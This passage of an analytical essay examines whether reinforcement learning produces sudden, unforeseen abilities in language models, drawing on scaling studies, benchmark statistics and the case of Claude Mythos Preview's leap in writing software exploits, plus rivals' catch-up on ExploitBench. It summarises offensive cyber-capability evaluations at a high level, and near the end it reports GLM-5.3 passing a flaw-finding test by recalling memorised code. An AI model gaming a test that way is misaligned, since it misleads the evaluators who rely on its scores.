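However, fine-tuning on worked solutions is an imperfect guide to gains from reinforcement learning, because it shows what a model can learn from good answers supplied to it, while reinforcement learning depends on answers the model finds for itself. Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen base model on mathematics in both ways. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 63.0% after fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, but only to 33.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning result correctly showed that the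 model could learn to score much higher, but it would have been far too high as a forecast of that reinforcement learning run.

The two methods also had opposite effects on programming, which neither targeted. Qwen's LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4% to 18.8% after fine-tuning on mathematics but rose to 35.3% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A trial run should therefore use the same kind of training as the full run, especially if the aim is to predict side effects. Tan's forecasts met this condition because every model size was trained with GRPO, but they covered average mathematics scores rather than the emergence of a single ability.

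### Partial credit

Partial credit can reveal progress before a model completes a whole task. Testers might count how many steps the model completes in a 20-step network attack, or how many tests its program passes. These scores are useful for forecasting only if they predict success on the full task.

The strongest evidence that a different score can make forecasts more reliable comes from agents that play video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game. The usual measure is average points per game, which does not track learning closely because an agent may improve a great deal before reaching the next large reward. The researchers therefore had every pair of agents play the same levels, counted the agent with more points on each level as the winner, and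 calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

Elo ratings rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in compute. In Craftax, each tenfold increase added about 224 rating points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent should win about 78% of the time. Forecasts based on Elo ratings stayed accurate at up to 100 times the compute, but forecasts based on average points did not.

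An Elo rating measures how much better one agent is than another, but not what either can do. A forecaster could know that the next agent will beat the current one on 78% of levels without knowing whether it will learn to defeat a particular monster. Zheng and colleagues also found that in Craftax, the best model size for a given amount of compute generally rose as compute increased, but temporarily fell along the way. They link this drop to ray interference, in which progress on one task holds back another, and argue against expecting scaling laws in every reinforcement learning environment.

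DELTA shows that partial credit can be a misleading measure of a language model's progress. The share of tests passed rose early and then plateaued, both on problems the model eventually mastered and on a harder family it never solved. The rate of fully correct programs, measured with enough attempts, would have been a better guide.

Partial credit is most useful when every part of a task is necessary and the tester knows which parts are still missing. If a model reliably completes 18 of the 20 steps in an attack and always fails the same two, the forecast depends only on those two steps.

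### When developers are surprised

As noted earlier, however, Pachocki has said that the results of OpenAI's large training runs sometimes surprise the company. OpenAI presumably has better forecasting tools than most academic groups, so his statement is good evidence that a leading laboratory's actual forecasts can miss something.

A team's surprise at a result suggests that its own forecast missed, but it is much weaker evidence that no one could have made a better one. In the invented example, a team that makes 100 attempts at each check would be surprised by the jump, although 100,000 attempts would have revealed it in advance. Surprises can also be disappointments, like Khatri's unstable runs, which had nothing to do with new abilities. Pachocki does not say whether OpenAI's surprises concerned average scores or particular skills.

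The same essay describes a broader forecast that proved correct. In mid-2023, early results from a project called RLSlow convinced Pachocki and his colleagues that they could scale up the training of reasoning models, and they did. People who correctly expected large overall gains could still have been surprised by individual results.

Better evidence would be a forecast that a laboratory recorded before a run, with a range of likely outcomes and the measurements behind it. If the laboratory had sampled heavily and done trial runs, a result far outside that range would be a strong case for an unforeseen ability. If it had never measured the ability in smaller runs, the surprise would be better explained by gaps in its testing.

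Pachocki also writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation (how training on some tasks affects a model's behaviour on others), and that one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. This is a more serious obstacle to forecasting than the occasional surprise, because rare successes, trial runs and partial credit can give warning only if someone has already thought of the ability and built a test for it. An ability that no one trained for may have no such test until after the model has shown it.

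## Sudden advances in released models

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best-known case of a released model that seemed to gain an ability suddenly and without being trained for it. It was so much better than earlier models at attacking software that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, which use it to find and repair flaws in important programs. The improvement was large and real. Because testers outside Anthropic have examined the model, outsiders know more about this advance than about most others, but they do not know what caused it.

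### Two exploits and 181

In early 2026, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in a program) but bad at exploiting them, which means writing code that uses a flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. It found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. But when Anthropic had it try to exploit the flaws it had reported, several hundred attempts produced only two working exploits.

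Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Mythos produced 181 exploits and gained partial control of the program in 29 other attempts. According to Anthropic's system card, this version of the test has 250 attempts, so Mythos succeeded about 72% of the time. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that limits the damage from such flaws, so these exploits would not have worked on an ordinary user's browser.

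Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mythos repeatedly picked out from different starting points. In all, Mythos used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. Mythos still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed the two flaws Mythos used most from the test.

Carlini and colleagues also ran their models on open-source programs and graded the worst crash each attempt caused, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and reached tier 5 on ten programs.

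Ten successes against zero is good evidence that Mythos was better at the task, since two equally able models would split ten successes that way only about once in a thousand times. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the task at all, because even if its true success rate were a tenth of Mythos's, it would have had a 37% chance of scoring zero.

### The same attempts, scored more leniently

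Anthropic later gave the Firefox test to other models. In the scores that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, the gap between models depends heavily on whether partial control counts:

| Model, in order of release | Working exploit | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72% | 84% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9% | 69% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 90% |
| Opus 5 | 52% | 87% |

Mythos Preview wrote about eight times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8, but it gained at least partial control only about 1.2 times as often. Opus 4.8 usually got part of the way and then failed. Like other all-or-nothing scores, the count of working exploits makes the difference look much larger.

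Within the Opus line, the success rate rose from under 1% with Opus 4.6 to 9% with Opus 4.8 and then to 52%. That is still very fast, but the increase came in two steps. The 9% may also understate what Anthropic's general training could produce at the time. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's security skills during training, and Anthropic says Opus 4.8 was only somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most security tests.

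### Tests from outside the company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cybersecurity skills since 2023. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of its expert-level challenges. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos completed 73% of them.

AISI also built a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The ability therefore appears suddenly when measured by finished attacks, even though the average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third.

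The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected network. Mythos's scores also kept rising as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt, so they depend on compute at answering time as well as on training.

AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but later reported that it had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI has pointed out that testers used two versions of the model, an early internal copy and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April, which probably explains the difference. No other model had completed this simulation by the time Opus 5 was released. Mythos 5, the more capable successor to Mythos Preview, had not completed it either, so a model can apparently do worse on a single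 test than its less capable predecessor.

#### Seven months ahead of trend

To judge how unusual the advance was, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security tests into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

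On this estimate, a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos in about November 2026, with a range from July 2026 to May 2027. Mythos arrived seven months early, which is a large departure from a trend that was little more than a year old. But Epoch AI calculated the trend afterwards, and some of the tests that best distinguish Mythos from other models did not exist in April.

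Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos model showed no clear jump in the ability to find software flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so they were also searching much harder. When Mythos examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

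#### Different tests, different jumps

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer tests that confirm the jump in models' ability to write exploits. In the first, Mythos gained full control through 21 of 41 known browser flaws, while no other model managed any under the same conditions. In the second, Mythos completed 157 of the 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 15.

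Cheng's third test gives a different impression. Models attack copies of financial programs that run on a blockchain, and they are scored on the value of their simulated thefts. Mythos stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Scores on this test had recently been doubling about every 0.7 months, and at that rate a 75% lead equals less than a month of progress. The test is a rough measure because it has only 12 programs, but it shows how much the apparent size of a jump depends on what the testers measure.

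### Did Anthropic train Mythos for this?

Carlini and colleagues claim that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos to have these abilities and that they came from more general training. If they are right, this is the most important known case of an ability that training did not target.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects instead that Mythos was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, and that this training produced most of the improvement. He calls the idea highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

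He gives several reasons. Attacks suit RLVR almost perfectly, because a program can easily check whether one worked and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had the systems to train models on long programming tasks, and its models programmed well enough that they would have succeeded occasionally, as reinforcement learning requires. Mythos also improved far more on security than on most other subjects, and in Millidge's experience, a spike like that usually comes from training aimed at the skill.

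The first two reasons show that such training would have been practical, not that it took place. The third reason is also weaker than it looks, because a general improvement can produce a spike on any test that gives no credit for an incomplete attack. On the Firefox test, a moderate lead in partial control accompanied a very large lead in working exploits.

Some public evidence shows that Anthropic was training models on security before Mythos. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that a small team worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing flaws. An undated Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, online by January 2026, sought staff for a "Cybersecurity RL" team. The job included building reinforcement learning tasks and adding them to the training of released models.

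Both documents are about defence. Anthropic said that with Sonnet 4.5 it avoided improvements that mainly help attackers, such as advanced exploitation. But defensive and offensive skills overlap, because finding a flaw and proving that it is real are part of exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made Mythos better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

The best evidence for Anthropic's account comes from Opus 5. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks, yet the model wrote working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test. If this is accurate, general training can produce most of Mythos's ability on that test. However, the claim also comes from Anthropic, so it is not independent evidence. Opus 5 could also have picked up security skills indirectly, for example if its training data included text written by a model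 that had them. Mythos's training data included text generated by other models.

Anthropic could have trained Mythos to find and repair flaws without rewarding working exploits. Its statement would then be true, and Millidge would be right that security training mattered but wrong that the company trained the model to attack. This seems the most likely explanation, given the job advertisement and the earlier work on Sonnet 4.5, but no public document confirms that Anthropic trained Mythos on such tasks.

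#### What would settle it

Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by listing the kinds of tasks used in Mythos's reinforcement learning, the share of RL compute used for each, and the outcomes that were rewarded. A task that rewarded taking control of a program would support Millidge. A list with no security tasks would support Anthropic's account, and a list whose only security tasks were defensive would support the explanation in between.

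Even a complete list would not show how much each kind of task contributed. To measure that, Anthropic would have to repeat part of the training without the security tasks and compare the two models' exploit scores. Doing this at full size would probably be too expensive, but a test on a smaller model or a short section of the run would still be informative. Scores from copies of the model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning would also help, and Anthropic may already have them.

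Anthropic could let outside reviewers inspect the training tasks confidentially, without making all of this public. It has already given them confidential details of a research advance behind Mythos.

### Size, data and reinforcement learning

Several other things changed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, whether or not security training took place. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats size as the most important of these. Mythos is larger than the Opus models, and he argues that its scores are roughly what one would expect from a larger model after a few more months of progress. On this view, the trend broke because Anthropic had learned to make good use of a model of this size.

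Millidge also thinks Mythos is much larger than its predecessors, but expects size to bring broad, modest gains rather than a sharp gain in one subject. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers and keeps the details secret. The Mythos system card describes the training data only as a mixture of public web pages, other datasets and text from other models, and says that "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" followed.

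Outsiders therefore have only one comparison with which to separate at least four possible causes: a larger network, different data, more or different reinforcement learning, and an undisclosed research advance. Suppose that a larger network or better reinforcement learning would each raise the success rate on some test from 1% to 10% on its own, and that the two together would raise it to 72%. Most of the gain would then come from the combination, so it would make little sense to ask what share is due to either one. To discover this, someone would have to train and test all four versions of the model, and outsiders have only the version with neither change and the version with both.

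Epoch AI found that the early version of Mythos was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security tasks and that the April version was much better. Both are versions of the same model, so they presumably have the same number of parameters. If so, the improvement must have come from later training rather than size. That training could have been reinforcement learning, on security or anything else, or other fine-tuning.

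Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos Preview is less useful because Anthropic has not published the size of either model, and Opus 5 also benefited from several more months of research. If Opus 5 is the smaller of the two, its 131 exploits suggest that a network as large as Mythos Preview's is not necessary.

Later models have not made this easier. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 and says in its summary that it pretrained the model on "large, diverse datasets", a description that would fit almost any language model.

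### New, abrupt, unforeseen, untargeted?

The evidence does not establish that Mythos's skill at writing exploits was strictly new. Opus 4.6 had already written two working exploits on the Firefox test, so it had the ability but rarely succeeded. The harder tests suggest a new ability more strongly, since Opus 4.6 never reached the top of the five-tier scale. But it had only one attempt at each starting point, and a fair test would give it a thousand or more attempts at each of the ten programs that Mythos took over. To show the effect of reinforcement learning, Mythos would also have to be compared with its own base model, which outsiders cannot test.

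For people defending software, the advance was abrupt. Anthropic's best public model almost always failed one test in early 2026, and the next leading model succeeded at it most of the time. It is less clear that the ability rose abruptly with scale or during training. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much more compute Mythos used, and the only model from the period in between with published results is the early copy, which was already about as good as GPT-5.5.

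People foresaw the ability but not its timing. In March 2026, Anthropic warned that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long. The company may already have known this, because it had been using an early version of Mythos internally since 24 February. Outsiders also had evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who points out that scores on Cybench, a set of security challenges, rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Mowshowitz says that he and others expected something like Mythos fairly soon, but he thinks the speed surprised even Anthropic.

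Opus 4.6's two successes were also the kind of early sign that can help a developer anticipate a jump if it keeps measuring the success rate. Anthropic has not published such measurements or any forecast of Mythos's exploit scores, so we cannot tell whether it was surprised because the jump was unpredictable or because nobody had tracked the success rate closely. Early in training, Anthropic noticed that the model was likely to be very capable in general, and it arranged a 24-hour safety review before using the model widely inside the company.

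Whether Mythos's exploit ability was untargeted depends on its training, which is disputed. Anthropic's statement and the results for Opus 5 are reasonable evidence that no task rewarded Mythos for producing working exploits. But training on defensive security could still have contributed a great deal to its exploit skills, so general training alone may not explain them.

### Why one test can leap while the average climbs

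Sudden advances also appear outside security, in broader measures of ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup.

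Over a longer period, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose much more steadily. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Fable 5.2 beat that trend by scoring 174, five points above the previous record. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. That is a noticeable jump, but much smaller than the one from 1% to 79%.

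The method behind the index explains how both can happen. It uses item response theory, which school examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. The theory places models and tests on the same scale and assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise as models improve. A test has a high s if its problems are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one of them can soon solve most. It has a low s if its problems vary widely in difficulty.

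Suppose the best model improves at a steady 14 points a year, and consider two invented tests. The first is steep, with s at about 0.63, and the second is shallow, with s at 0.1:

| Months | Gain on the index | Steep test | Shallow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 40% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4% | 46% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 16% | 52% |
| 6 | 7.0 | 46% | 57% |
| 8 | 9.3 | 79% | 63% |

Scores on the steep test rise from 1% to 79% in eight months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, even though the underlying improvement never speeds up. Alexander makes the same point about Mythos with an imaginary AI whose IQ rises by one point a year. If every task on a test required an IQ of 120, this AI would score 0% for years and then suddenly 100%.

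Averaging also hides leaps in scores on single tests, just as it hides jumps in single skills during training. The tests that attract attention are usually those where scores are most likely to leap, because researchers replace a test once models have nearly mastered it and choose new problems that current models fail. If models keep improving, scores on many of the new tests will start near zero and then rise quickly.

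Anthropic calculated its own version of such an index for Mythos, but the model's position was very uncertain because most of the available tests were too easy for it. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as they had before, depending on where one divides the two periods. Mowshowitz also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who compared Mythos with other companies' models and found no general acceleration. By Naam's calculation, Claude models had been behind OpenAI's, and Mythos put them narrowly ahead. Others dispute whether the comparison is meaningful.

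The trend did not steepen further with the next model, Mythos 5. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, judged its results for the model consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own index.

The invented steep test shows only that steady progress could explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3. A developer might also have trained its models on similar puzzles, which would raise this score much faster than general ability. Scores from the models released between March and November would help to distinguish the two explanations. If progress was steady, the scores should pass through values such as 4%, 16% and 46% as the index rises. Training on similar puzzles could instead lift one company's model far above others with about the same index score.

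## Whether other laboratories' training would produce the same jumps

The argument for expecting surprises ends with the claim that laboratories with similar methods should get similar jumps in ability. Recent history supports this claim for broad gains in reasoning and for abilities that several laboratories deliberately train. The claim is much weaker for side effects of training, because the same reinforcement learning can make one base model better at a task and another worse.

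### What the laboratories have disclosed

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI described in technical reports how they trained their early reasoning models. Their methods are closely related. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, and Alibaba used it for Qwen3. Moonshot used a different update rule for Kimi k1.5, but like GRPO, it compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. Alibaba used only 3,995 problems for the main stage of reinforcement learning, in which its largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% within 170 steps.

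The leading American companies have said much less:

| Laboratory | Disclosed | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1's algorithm, rewards, stages and settings | The full set of training problems |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5's update rule, length penalty and way of choosing problems | The problems themselves |
| Alibaba | Qwen3's training stages, main algorithm and number of problems | The problems themselves |
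| OpenAI | That o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think | Algorithm, tasks, model size and RL compute |
| Google DeepMind | That Gemini 2.5's rewards came from automatic checks and from other models | Algorithm, tasks and RL compute |
| Anthropic | General descriptions of its data and training | Algorithm, tasks, RL compute and the research advance behind Mythos |
| Meta | How Muse Spark's scores rose with training, and its penalty for long thinking | Algorithm, tasks and RL compute |

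Some Chinese companies still publish their methods. *GLM-5* (2026), by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University, describes a system that generates answers and updates the model separately, so that neither process has to wait for the other.

The missing lists of tasks matter more than the missing algorithms because the tasks determine what a model practises. Two laboratories could run the same algorithm on different tasks and teach their models quite different things. Tasks can also be expensive. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to train ChatGPT Agent, and that such replicas often cost about $20,000 each.

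### From o1 to R1

The first big gain from reasoning training spread quickly. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and released a preview of it the same day. Within about four months, two Chinese companies had matched it on AIME 2024:

| Date | Model | AIME 2024, one attempt per problem |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1, announced but not yet released | 74.4% |
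| November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% |
| November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1, released version | 79.2% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% |
| January 2025 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% |
| January 2025 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 73.3% |
| February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3% |

The developers tested under slightly different conditions, so small gaps between their models' scores mean little. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the scores of R1, Kimi k1.5 and the released o1 are within one problem of each other. The reasoning models' gains over ordinary models were far larger. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, scored 39.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23.3% with its extended thinking turned off.

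OpenAI had not published its algorithm, and it showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so rivals could not train on the full text. But they knew from the announcement that the approach worked, and they already had a reinforcement learning algorithm to use, GRPO, which DeepSeek had published seven months earlier.

This is strong evidence that training at other laboratories will also produce a general gain in mathematical reasoning. But all these companies were trying to improve their models at mathematics, and an average score on a mathematics test does not show whether the models also gained the same unplanned abilities.

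### The same training on different models

A more direct test comes from the coverage experiments described earlier, in which Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT identical mathematics training. They also tested both models on other subjects:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
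| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2% → 46.4% | 36.7% → 32.5% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. In two of those eight, at least one model's score changed by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the other six. A laboratory that had seen only Qwen's results would have expected mathematics training to improve planning and harm tool use, and it would have been wrong about both for Gemma.

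Part of the difference may come from the stage of training rather than the model family, because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Even then, predicting one laboratory's results from another's would be risky, since laboratories also differ in what they do before reinforcement learning.

The strategy theory from the same study explains how identical training can have opposite effects. If training on one kind of problem fully carries over to another, the model drops the strategies that training did not favour and keeps its original preferences among the rest. Its chance of choosing a strategy that works on the new problem becomes

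(original share of strategies that are both favoured and work) ÷ (original share of all favoured strategies)

Suppose training favours strategies A and B, while the new problem needs A or C:

| Strategy | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (favoured, works) | 30% | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| B (favoured, fails) | 10% | 25% | 30% | 75% |
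| C (not favoured, works) | 20% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| D (not favoured, fails) | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance of a working strategy | 50% | 75% | 60% | 25% |

The first model improves and the second gets much worse, although both went through the same training and the second was better at the start. To predict this, a laboratory would need to know how often its own model used each strategy before training, which it could not learn from another laboratory's results.

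Small changes in the training problems can matter too. Qwen scored 33.1% on AIME 2024 after training on 48,000 mathematics problems, and 46.2% when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems. Its score for following instructions fell in both cases, slightly more with the added problems. There was only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be luck.

#### Habits from pretraining

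Some models are better prepared for reinforcement learning than others. In the Countdown experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5-3B, which already had useful reasoning habits, ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B at about 30%. The examples that closed this gap worked even when their answers were wrong.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, the researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to contain more of these habits. The same reinforcement learning then improved Llama about as fast as Qwen. A laboratory whose model fails to reproduce a rival's gain may therefore need different pretraining text, perhaps only a small amount, rather than a different algorithm.

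#### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Its score on MATH500 rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 when they rewarded wrong answers, and 21.4 when they rewarded answers at random. With Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, the spurious rewards often produced no gain.

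Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything on average, because a good answer is as likely to be punished as a bad one. But GRPO limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability, and this limit affects rare and common tokens differently. If a probability can rise by at most one fifth, a token at 10% can reach only 12%, but the limit never stops a token at 90% from rising, because one fifth more than 90% is over 100%. Shao and colleagues concluded that this makes a model do more of what it already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that, with random rewards, such updates mainly change how varied a model's choices are.

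Training helped Qwen by strengthening a habit it already had. Before training, Qwen wrote computer code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, without running it, and these answers were more often right than the others. After training, the share rose above 90%, even with spurious rewards. Models without this habit had no similar one for training to strengthen.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers another explanation, in which training makes Qwen recall answers to test problems it saw during pretraining. Under either explanation, another laboratory that used the same training on a different base model would miss most of the gain.

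*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found similar differences within one model. Researchers applied reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its earlier training and tested them on artificial school mathematics problems. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards, while later copies improved with correct rewards and some from mid-training, a late stage, reached high accuracy even with random rewards. Memorised answers are less likely to explain these results because the problems were artificial. A laboratory that tried the same reinforcement learning too early could wrongly conclude that it does not work.

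### How quickly rivals caught up with Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits allows a test on a much more specific ability. The 41 browser flaws mentioned earlier come from ExploitBench, which tests exploits against V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. It awards up to 16 points per flaw, giving some for intermediate steps and the full score for full control, so it measures partial progress as well as complete success.

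| Model | When it appeared | Average score | Flaws with full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 62% | 21 of 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | 34% | 2 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | June 2026 | 24% | 0 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 32% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | August 2026 | 54% | Not given |

The figures for Mythos and GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, and are for runs that allowed occasional prompts to keep working. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's score itself. The testers may have used different settings, so small gaps in the table are less reliable than large ones.

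#### OpenAI, Google and Meta

GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview, but SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that its successor, GPT-5.6, scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by mid-August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (not the Cheng who compared Qwen and Gemma) had predicted that models at Mythos's level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months.

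There is less evidence about Google. Bugcrowd, a security company that helped build ExploitBench, said that when the test came out, Gemini could gain some control inside V8's sandbox. Escaping the sandbox is harder. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete, multi-stage attacks, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. Epoch AI lists scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same test.

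Muse Spark scored zero even though Meta had reported smooth gains from reinforcement learning on that model. Reinforcement learning can evidently work well in general without producing this skill. However, the test counts only completed attacks, so Muse Spark could have made progress that its score doesn't show.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, were still far behind on exploits in early summer 2026. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's security skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which had almost always failed Anthropic's Firefox test. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits.

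Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap a little. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. But on ExploitBench it never gained full control, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

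Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, two months after GLM-5.2. Anthropic tested it against Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, with ten attempts per flaw. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Since Anthropic had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, the result is good evidence that the two models were about equally able on this test.

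Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks described earlier in a six-hour test. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed 157 with a two-hour limit, and the newer Mythos 5 completed 247 in six hours.

Memory may also have helped GLM-5.3 on some tests. The security company Irregular had it look for flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding the flaw. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. This result concerns finding flaws, though, and Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code.

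#### Millidge's forecast

Four days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Millidge predicted in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) that existing open-weight base models could reach similar skill at cyberattacks with similar reinforcement learning, probably within a year. He thought the scarce ingredients were training tasks, worked examples and software for running the tasks, rather than a base model of Mythos's size.

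On ExploitBench, the forecast came true in less than five months. Lambert (2026) concludes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that "by all measures" GLM-5.3 crosses the threshold Mythos set. That overstates the case, given the ExploitGym results, but the forecast's deadline is not until April 2027.

Millidge also seems to have been right about the method. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the base has 743 billion parameters. Millidge guessed that Mythos had 10 trillion or more. If the guess is even roughly right, the gains did not require a model of Mythos's size.

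GLM-5.3 therefore shows that later training alone can take a model from about Opus 4.6's level to about Mythos Preview's, at least on ExploitBench. Anthropic may not have got there the same way, because a larger network might have produced part of the gain in Mythos.

### Shared methods, shared tasks or copying

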